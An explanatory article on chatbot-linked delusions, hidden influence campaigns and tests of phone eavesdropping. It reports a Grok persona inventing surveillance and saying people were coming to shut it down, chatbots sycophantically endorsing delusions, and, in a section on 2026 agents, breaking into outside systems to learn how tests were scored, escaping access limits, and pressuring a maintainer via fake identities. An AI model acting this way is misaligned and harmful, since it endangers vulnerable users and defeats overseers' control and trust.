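### Why a chatbot continues a story

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next in the conversation, which includes the chatbot's own earlier replies. If the chatbot said on Monday that the company was spying on the user, a reply on Tuesday that builds on that claim fits the conversation better than one that drops it.

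The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues describe this as role play. A chatbot starts out playing a helpful assistant, but a user can unintentionally draw it into another role. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, the social psychologist Luke Nicholls, of City University of New York, says that models learn from a great deal of fiction, where the main character is often at the centre of events, and that a chatbot can start to respond as if the user's life were the plot of a novel.

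Chatbots are trained on text that includes decades of stories and essays about machines that become conscious, hide their powers and choose one human to confide in. When a person asks a chatbot whether it is secretly such a machine, the question resembles the opening of one of these stories, and the chatbot may say yes because that continues the story. That answer is no better evidence of a hidden superintelligence than a similar line in a novel.

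Companies also write some of the characters that chatbots play. In 2025 the website of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed the instructions for several of its characters. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, these included Ani, a romantic anime girl, and a character instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

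### Adam Hourican and Ani

Adam Hourican is a former civil servant in his 50s who lives alone in Northern Ireland. In a BBC story published in May 2026, he said he had downloaded Grok out of curiosity. After his cat died in early August 2025, he was soon talking to Grok's character Ani for four or five hours a day. "It came across very, very kind", he said.

After a few days, Ani told Hourican that it could feel, although nobody had programmed it to, and that he could help it reach full consciousness. It also said that xAI was watching them. It claimed to have read the company's meeting logs, described a meeting where staff had discussed him, and listed who attended, from senior executives to junior employees. Hourican looked up the names and found that the people were real, as was a company in Northern Ireland that xAI was supposedly paying to follow him. He took this as evidence that the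 story was true.

Two weeks into the conversations, Ani said that it was fully conscious and could develop a cure for cancer. Both of Hourican's parents had died of cancer, and he had told Ani this. Meanwhile, a large drone hovered over his house for two weeks. He filmed the drone, and Ani said it belonged to the surveillance company. Then his phone's passcode stopped working.

Late one night that month, Ani told him that people were coming to kill him and shut it down. SAN's *Grok told him he was in danger. He got ready for ‘war’* quotes more of the recording, including the line "I don't care if they think I'm a hallucination." At three in the morning he had a knife and a hammer in front of him on the kitchen table. He picked up the hammer, played a song to prepare for a fight, and went outside, but the street was empty.

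He came out of the belief over the following weeks, after reading press stories about people with similar experiences. He still worries that if a van had been parked there, he would have smashed its windscreen with the hammer. He had no history of delusions, mania or psychosis. He smoked cannabis occasionally but says he had recently cut back. xAI did not respond to the BBC's request for comment.

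### Why the real names proved nothing

Hourican sensibly checked the names, but his search could show only that these people existed, not whether they had held a meeting about him. Executives' names appear in the news, and junior employees' names often appear on professional profiles and research papers. A model that has learned from such pages, or can search them, can easily put real names into an invented meeting.

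The likelihood ratio makes this more exact. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The names would almost certainly be real if xAI had held the meeting, but they would probably be real, say nine times out of ten, even if the chatbot had made it up, so the ratio is about 1.1. If the story had a one in a thousand chance of being true before the search, finding that the names are real would raise it to about 1.1 in a thousand.

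Ani supplied no detail that only a person at the meeting could know and that Hourican could confirm without the chatbot. Such a detail would have been much better evidence. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) includes invented claims like Ani's in its provisional account of these delusions. They are usually called hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces as if they were fact.

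The drone and the locked phone are different because they happened outside the chat. Hourican says he still can't explain the phone, and the BBC did not report who flew the drone. Both may have had ordinary causes. Ani named an owner for the drone, but the chatbot had no evident way of knowing who owned it.

### The 14 interviews and the 414 cases

Hourican was one of 14 people from six countries who told the BBC about delusions they experienced after using various chatbots. Their conversations usually began with practical questions and became personal or philosophical. Often the chatbot then claimed to be sentient and urged the user towards a shared mission, such as founding a company or protecting the AI from attack. Many of the users came to believe somebody was watching them.

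A neurologist in Japan, whom the BBC calls Taka, came to believe that he could read minds and that there was a bomb in his backpack. He says ChatGPT confirmed both ideas, though the logs he shared don't cover the backpack incident. His delusions continued after he stopped using ChatGPT. He attacked his wife, was arrested and spent two months in hospital.

Some of the 14 have joined a support group run by the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded after a family member had a crisis involving AI. The project had collected 414 cases from 31 countries by the time of the BBC report.

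Neither number shows how common these delusions are among chatbot users. The BBC looked for people who had had delusions, so its 14 interviews can't show how many users have none. The 414 are people who heard of the project and got in touch, or whose relatives did. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man who contacted the project after a newspaper article mentioned it, so the count depends partly on press coverage. Many others may never have heard of it or may be too ashamed to write. Dividing 414 by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users gives about one in two million, but this is not an estimate of the rate of delusions.

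OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 people.

OpenAI's estimate is based on what people type, and the "possible signs" it counts are not diagnoses. It also doesn't show that chatbots are making half a million people ill, because we don't know what would have happened without them. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so any group of 800 million people would include well over two million who have it, and some of them will be unwell in any week. The estimate does show that a very large number of people in crisis may be talking to a chatbot, which is a good reason to care how it replies.

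### A survey of young adults

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 online in July 2025. After the researchers removed incomplete and careless responses, 952 people remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI. A standard screening test placed 241 of these users at elevated risk of psychosis. The test identifies people who may need a proper assessment, many of whom will never become ill.

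| Habit | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Used one on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Typical session lasts over 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% |

The first three differences are too large to put down to chance, but the last could be due to chance, although the paper's summary lists it among the findings. People with higher risk scores were also more likely to use AI for emotional support, with a correlation of 0.33.

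Buck and Maheux also wrote a set of statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Some expressed suspicious or grandiose thoughts about AI, and others described using it to support such thoughts. Depending on the statement, 13.3% to 30.7% of the people at elevated risk agreed. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't establish whether frequent use raises the risk or whether people who are already frightened or lonely turn to chatbots more often. The second explanation is at least as plausible.

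### Real chat logs

Unlike questionnaires, chat logs record exactly what the chatbot wrote. In a March 2026 preprint summarised by Augustin and colleagues, Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. Conversations tended to go on longer when the chatbot expressed romantic interest or endorsed the delusion. The logs averaged about 20,000 messages per user, so we can infer little from them about people who use chatbots only occasionally.

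In a January 2026 preprint, Sharma and colleagues studied a much broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. Such conversations were more common when people talked about their relationships. Users often came back for more validation and rarely asked the chatbot to test a belief against reality.

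The two results are compatible because a rate per conversation can be tiny even when a few people have hundreds of such conversations. The users in Moore's study averaged about 250 conversations each.

### Court decisions about delusions involving AI

*Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (Hudon and Pagé, 2026) examined 29 Quebec judgments about people with psychotic disorders whose delusions involved AI. AI was central to the delusion in 15 judgments, for example because the person believed it controlled their life, and a minor detail in the other 14.

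The records described violence towards others in 12 of the 15 central cases and 8 of the other 14. With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance. There was a clearer difference in how often the violence was directly linked to the AI belief, which happened in 9 of the central cases and 2 of the others. The judges based their assessments of danger mostly on past violence, drug use, and whether the person accepted treatment.

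The overall rate of violence is high because the cases came from courts, which seldom discuss the dangerousness of a frightened person who harms nobody. Hudon and Pagé also studied delusions about AI without asking whether these people had used chatbots. Their tables give conflicting figures for some other counts, such as how many people lacked insight into their illness, so those results need caution.

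### How models respond to delusional prompts

Nicholls and his colleagues tested five models in simulated conversations developed by psychologists and found that Grok was the most likely to lead a user further into a delusion. Nicholls told the BBC that Grok would start role-playing without any context and could "say terrifying things in the first message". The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the research, adds that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini also often reinforced delusions, while Claude and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 gave safer responses.

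The gap between OpenAI's two models suggests that this behaviour can change from one version to the next. Rankings therefore go out of date quickly, and the companies have since released newer models. Brisson considers such tests limited, and says the Human Line Project has also heard from people who had crises while using the safer models. A scripted test can't easily reproduce 300 hours in which one person and a chatbot adapt to each other.

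In another 2026 study, by Shen and colleagues, clinicians rated some chatbot answers to prompts with psychotic content as inappropriate or only partly appropriate. Answering appropriately is difficult because bluntly telling a frightened person they are deluded may end the conversation without changing the belief. Clinicians dealing with a crisis spend more time asking what the belief is and how it affects the person than disputing it.

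### The dispute over cause

Psychiatrists disagree about the chatbot's role in these cases. It might bring on an illness, or something like one, in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. It might worsen an existing or emerging illness. Or the person might have become ill anyway, with the chatbot replacing the radio or the satellite as the subject of the delusion. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* calls these roles catalyst, amplifier and object. It adds a fourth, co-author, for a chatbot that helps develop a harmful story. A chatbot in any of the other three roles could also do this.

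The third explanation has historical support. Hamilton Morrin, one of the psychiatrists who described the amplification spiral, and his colleagues found three common themes: a revelation about the nature of reality, a sentient or divine AI, and a romantic bond with it. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that all three resemble much older delusions. But a chatbot can reply and encourage the belief, which Matthews's air loom could not, so familiar content doesn't show that the chatbot had no effect.

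Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says psychosis associated with chatbots is rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, but can also affect people without them. Those people have typically been using chatbots for hours on end and neglecting sleep, food and company. He and his colleagues published the first clinical case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot. The patient relapsed after returning to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so either could have caused the relapse.

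The chatbot's role is even harder to determine in a case from London. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also had a cold for a week, with a slight fever, confusion and no sleep. Physical illness and sleeplessness can each cause such symptoms, and she might have started asking a chatbot about past lives because she was already becoming unwell.

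The three explanations do predict different things, so better data could separate them:

| Explanation | First psychotic episodes across the population | Dated chat logs and medical records |
|---|---|---|
| New illness | More of them where heavy chatbot use spreads | No symptoms before heavy use began |
| Worsening of an existing illness | Perhaps earlier or more severe episodes, and more relapses | Symptoms first, then a decline as use increases |
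| Old illness with new content | No change, except that more patients mention AI | The usual course, whatever the chatbot writes |

Chat logs alone can't show whether a chatbot strengthened someone's delusion. The early signs of psychosis can be faint and last for months, so a person who seems well when the conversations begin may already be ill. Researchers would need to assess a large group of people before any of them used chatbots heavily, then follow both those who went on to do so and those who didn't. Trying to give people delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but a trial could assign existing users to a more or a less agreeable chatbot and measure how certain they become of ordinary beliefs.

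Some of what looks like new illness may not be psychosis. Augustin and colleagues suggest that when previously healthy people are drawn in, the process may be more like accepting a conspiracy theory or a cult's teachings with nobody around to disagree. Hourican's recovery would fit that, since newspaper articles about other people helped change his mind, though the BBC report mentions no diagnosis.

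Doctors could collect some of the missing evidence now by asking patients about chatbots and, with permission, reading their chat logs. Until recently, few of them had reason to ask. The Observer reported, in an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, that a man named Jim entered a British psychiatric hospital in April 2025 after begging the police to take him to jail. His doctors now think that extended chatbot use led to his psychotic episode, but nobody made the connection for months.

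## Documented cases of hidden influence by automated systems

Researchers, governments and companies have all influenced people in hidden ways. The 689,003 people in Facebook's best-known experiment didn't know they were in one, whereas Adam Hourican knew from the start that Ani was a chatbot. The known cases are a useful comparison for someone who suspects a secret AI, because they show who has done such things and how much effect it had.

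### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some friends' posts out of some users' feeds to see whether this would affect what those users wrote. Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones, while two control groups had posts omitted at random. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages, but users could not tell from their feeds that anything was missing.

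Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own updates. The share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each during the week of the study, so this was about one fewer positive word for every five people. The share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what statisticians conventionally call small.

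The researchers' conclusion that friends' emotions on Facebook influence our moods goes further than their evidence. A word count can treat "not happy" as positive, and people who see sober posts may write more soberly without feeling sadder.

Users found out in June 2014, more than two years after the experiment, and only because Kramer and colleagues published their paper. The researchers argued that people had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that July, the journal's editor, Inder Verma, accepted that US rules on research consent did not bind a private company, but he was still concerned that Facebook might not have properly obtained consent or let people opt out. The researchers described the experiment as one of the tests Facebook uses to continually develop its feed, so there were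 presumably others that nobody published.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

A later experiment tested whether AI could change people's stated opinions. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not tell its members or moderators about the experiment.

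Researchers who secretly ran AI bots on a Reddit forum tried to start 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still read the forum but other people couldn't see their posts. The remaining 13 continued, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. Some accounts told false life stories, with one claiming to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

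The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post it was answering. The community version was trained on past comments that had changed someone's mind. The personalised version also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI made from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the instructions for that AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

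The researchers measured success in deltas, symbols that the person who posted an opinion gives to comments that made them reconsider it.

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The gap between the first two rows is too small to mean anything in a sample of this size. The personalised version had a good deal of known or inferred information about each person, but there is no sign that this made its arguments more persuasive.

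A delta shows that somebody publicly acknowledged a good argument. It can mark a complete change of mind or a small adjustment. The researchers did not check a month later whether the change had lasted. The forum also attracts people who already accept that they may be wrong. So the 18% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary people a hidden AI could convert.

The figure has other problems. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded any post that later disappeared, leaving 478. If people who were unimpressed deleted their posts more often, the success rate is too high. The accounts earned 137 deltas across all 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although many of those comments were presumably follow-ups in the same conversation. Another AI had also selected each AI comment from 16 drafts, while the human figure includes all replies, even hurried ones. The researchers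 partly answered this last objection by comparing the personalised version with experienced users who had each earned at least 30 deltas. It did better than about 98% of them.

According to the draft, no member raised the concern that AI had written the comments. The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025, as their ethics plan required. About a month later, after complaining to the university, the moderators told the members in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The first people to argue with these accounts therefore waited about five months to learn that they were automated, though anyone who had suspected it in January would have been right.

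The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later argued that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quoted Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish, so the results rest on an anonymous draft that no journal has reviewed.

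### Propaganda operations that used ChatGPT

Much of what the public knows about propagandists' use of AI comes from the companies whose chatbots they use, especially OpenAI, which bans the accounts involved and publishes reports on them. OpenAI rates each operation from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far its material spread. Low categories mean that the material hardly left the operation's own accounts, and progressively higher ones mean that it reached real audiences, the established media, and then politicians.

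OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 contains the first operation it has placed in Category 5. People in Russia secretly ran a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who employed them. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person the staff dealt with. In one case, the operation contributed to public tension between Ukraine and Poland, according to OpenAI's statement in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

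The same report covers an operation from Iran that used seven invented journalists to sell commentary on the US-Iran conflict to real publications. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* notes that these were small to medium outlets. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026. One of the journalists was supposedly an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency page placed his account in Iran.

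OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a website called the International Burke Institute, registered about 18 months before the report appeared. The site claimed to be a community of experts in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI's investigators traced AI-written social media posts back to it. Of the 36 articles they checked on the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One text called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light" where Germans say "traffic-light coalition".

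An even simpler mistake exposed a Chinese operation to intimidate Chinese dissidents abroad. A law enforcement official had used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of his work, and OpenAI read it, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT*. The diary described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn one dissident that they had broken the law. They also faked another dissident's death using an obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and rumours of that death had appeared online in 2023.

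A hidden campaign targeted these dissidents individually, and any of them who suspected it were correct. The Chinese state had an obvious reason to single them out, since they criticised it in public.

Most of the operations OpenAI has described reached far fewer people than Dark Clark did.

| Operation | Reach | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-emdash Line (China) | Most posts drew little or no response, and replies often came from the operation's own accounts | 2 | OpenAI |
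| Newstop Africa (Russia) | 172 followers on X, and about 255,000 YouTube views across 50 videos | 3 when first assessed | OpenAI |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of several Telegram channels | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Invented journalists (Iran) | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 | NDTV |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Public comment by politicians in several countries | 5 | CNA |

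None of this measures whether anyone changed their mind. A reader can finish a planted article and disagree with it, or stop after the headline. The operators' own claims are not reliable evidence either. Their internal reports seemed to inflate the results with misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The Russian group also asked ChatGPT to find incidents it could take credit for.

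OpenAI has an interest in appearing vigilant, and it sees these operations mainly through the accounts that used its chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models. Much of what they asked ChatGPT to do was office work. For instance, one group described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used ChatGPT to format data for worksheets and polish work reports.

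### How well AI can persuade

An operation with 172 followers may fail because nobody sees its material, so its failure is weak evidence of how persuasive AI can be when people pay attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

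The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Nearly half of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between a quarter and a third of those who had talked to a human. None of the 275 human persuaders clearly did better than the AI average.

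The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which suggests that a claim can help persuade even when it is wrong.

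In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser, or after an unrelated chat. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

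The donation experiment slightly weakens the LessWrong commenter's objection that there is no evidence an AI can get a chosen individual to do a specific thing. But the result is an average over many people, so it can't be used to predict what a particular person will do. The participants had also agreed to a conversation and gave it their attention for ten minutes or more. A feed can't answer a viewer's objections with a dozen more facts, so these results apply much more to chatbots and fake accounts that hold conversations than to the clip the woman saw in her kitchen.

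### Feeds that change people without anyone intending it

Feeds might still influence people in a slower way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that software built to maximise clicks could change its users without anyone planning it. The software could get more clicks by showing people what they already like, but also by changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thought that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software could push its users towards extremes without holding any opinions or understanding what a person is.

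Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user sees 100 clips a day and clicks on 10. The feed then shows her more one-sided material for 30 days, during which she clicks on only 8 a day, and afterwards she clicks on 13. The feed loses 60 clicks in the first month, makes them up within the next 20 days, and has a net gain of 945 over the year. Software designed to maximize clicks over a year might therefore make this change, while software designed to maximize only the current day's clicks would not, because the change reduces clicks at first.

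X's ranking formula has no term for how the user will behave next year, so on its own it doesn't fit Russell's account well. But companies also compare versions of their feeds over weeks and can keep the one that people use longest. This could gradually favour versions that change people, even if each version is optimised only for the next post. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, showed in a simulation that a system rewarded over the long run can learn to polarise its users first and gain clicks later. But the simulated users were simple mathematical models, and real people may be harder to influence.

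Around the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part in experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users, giving some of them a feed in date order for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation or knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much about 23,000 people saw from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on eight measures of political attitudes.

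That result seems to count against Russell's claim, but three months without a ranking system may not undo the effects of years with one. Meta also took emergency measures around the election that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in its feeds. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that the experiment's comparison feed was therefore not quite Meta's usual one.

Later experiments on X found effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts hostile to political opponents or democratic norms either up or down. People who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about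 2 points colder. The researchers compared this 2-point change to roughly three years of change in American attitudes, which makes the same result sound larger.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the date-ordered feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party loyalty and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable effect, perhaps because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. If so, the 2020 experiments may have found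 little partly because they removed the ranking instead of introducing it.

These results support a modest version of Russell's claim, that a feed can change people's opinions without their knowing it. They don't show that the software gains by making people more predictable, because none of these experiments measured predictability. A test of that would check whether a company's guesses about a user improve faster than extra data alone would explain, and only the company has the records to do this easily. The X experiment also can't show whether anyone at the company wanted the political tilt. It ran in 2023, but users couldn't read about the effect until the results appeared in 2026.

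### AI agents acting without permission in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using other software. In 2026, several agents took unauthorised actions. In the best-known incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

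The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The incidents went back to April, so Anthropic may have disclosed the first breach more than three months after it happened. In September an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported that incident within about five days.

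These cases were break-ins and escapes, and none involved an attempt to change what ordinary people believed. An agent described in an August report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, came closer. It used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real piece of software, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. This was hidden influence in the full sense, because a machine was pressing a particular person while hiding the source of the messages.

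Someone who already believes in a hidden superintelligence may reasonably find these incidents alarming. They show that AI systems can deceive people and act outside their instructions, sometimes for weeks or months before the public hears of it. But these agents were products that known companies were testing. They left records that investigators could read, and their aims were related to the tasks they were working on.

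### What the known cases share

Each deliberate campaign had identifiable people, or at least an identifiable country, behind it and a known goal: a research result, a better reputation for Russia, or a dissident's silence. The campaigns used ordinary posts, articles and accounts. Where anyone measured the effect on opinion or behaviour, the average usually shifted by a few points.

The people influenced rarely discovered it themselves. Facebook's users did not notice the missing posts, and Reddit's members did not recognise the AI comments. Both groups learned about them from the researchers. OpenAI found the propaganda operations in its own records. A person can therefore be influenced without feeling anything unusual, so feeling steered is a poor guide to whether it is happening.

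Only discovered cases can appear on such a list. If the Zurich team had kept quiet, their accounts might still look like 13 opinionated strangers. Clumsy operations are easier to find than careful ones, so the known cases probably make hidden influence look clumsier and shorter-lived than it is. They also can't show how many others there are, and someone could keep such a secret for longer than the longest known delay, which was more than two years.

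## How researchers test for hidden influence

Outsiders can look for hidden influence without waiting for whoever is responsible to admit it, and specific suspicions are easier to test than vague ones. "Something is steering me" is very hard to test, but the belief that phones listen to private conversations to target adverts is easier, because a phone that did this would have to use its microphone, use power and transmit data.

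### How many people think their phones listen

For *My phone must be listening!* (2025), Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues surveyed 886 adults in three countries in spring 2023. They described an advert that seems to follow from an offline conversation and asked how likely various explanations were. They also measured conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to believe in conspiracy theories.

| | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
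|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 300 | 293 | 293 |
| Think it likely that a device was listening | 72% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Named listening before seeing a list of explanations (people who had seen such an advert) | 47.2% | 20.2% | 27.6% |
| Correlation of the belief with conspiracy mentality | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Correlation of the belief with how often people noticed such adverts | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

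The correlation with conspiracy mentality is modest, at 0.38, and accounts for about 14% of the differences between people. The scale also includes an item on whether organisations closely monitor all citizens, which someone could agree with simply because they know how online advertising works. People who were confident with technology were no less likely to believe in listening.

The belief did not exclude other explanations either. The American respondents gave slightly higher ratings to the explanation that the advert came from data about their interests. In a British poll, YouGov found that three in five smartphone owners thought their phone was probably listening to them. But when it asked why people had seen an advert for something they had just talked about, only 22% blamed listening, while 39% blamed browsing history or other personal data. The share of people found to hold this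 belief therefore depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

Frequently noticing adverts related to their conversations may lead people to believe their devices are listening, or that belief may lead them to notice more of these adverts. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations. *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2024), which covers the same three countries, reports that people mainly hear about the phenomenon through social media.

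### What researchers found when they watched the phones

In the best-known test, *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), researchers at Northeastern University collected 17,260 Android apps and examined their code. Of these apps, 43.8% asked for permission to use the microphone. The researchers then ran 9,100 apps that could leak sound or pictures, using a program to press the buttons. They routed the phones' traffic through a proxy, a computer that sits between a phone and the internet and can decrypt what the phone sends, and searched that traffic for images, video and audio.

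No app appeared to send audio, but the researchers found 21 transmissions of images or video. They judged 12 to be leaks because users would not expect them or because they were unencrypted. GoPuff, a delivery app, recorded its own screen from the moment it opened and sent the video to an analytics company called Appsee. In at least one case, the video included the user's postcode. An app for two conferences sent 45 screenshots to another company, and one of them showed a message to a contact. Android required no permission for this kind of recording. GoPuff removed the recording software after the researchers reported it.

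The test found no app among the 9,100 that sent audio covertly, but the apps were not a random sample and the test could miss cases. With a random sample and a test that caught every case, this result would mean with 95% confidence that fewer than about one app in 3,000 sends audio covertly. The researchers chose many of the apps for their popularity, and one very popular app would matter more than thousands of obscure ones. They did not study what apps do in the background, when covert listening would be most useful. When they tried their method on an app of their own, they recovered every kind of file except raw audio. Two voice assistants also turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text, which a search for sound files would miss.

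That last gap matters because text takes far less data than audio. Sixteen hours of compressed speech at 16 kilobits a second comes to about 115 megabytes a day, which would be hard to hide. A transcript of 15,000 words is only about 90 kilobytes. But transcribing all day would use a lot of power, so the battery should drain noticeably faster.

In 2019 the mobile security company Wandera tested whether phones listen in to target adverts. For half an hour a day over three days, it played pet-food adverts in a room with an iPhone and a Samsung phone, and kept identical phones in a silent room. The phones exposed to the adverts showed no pet-food advertising afterwards, and no notable rise in battery or data use. With four phones and an hour and a half of sound, the test could only rule out a fairly crude system that reacts quickly.

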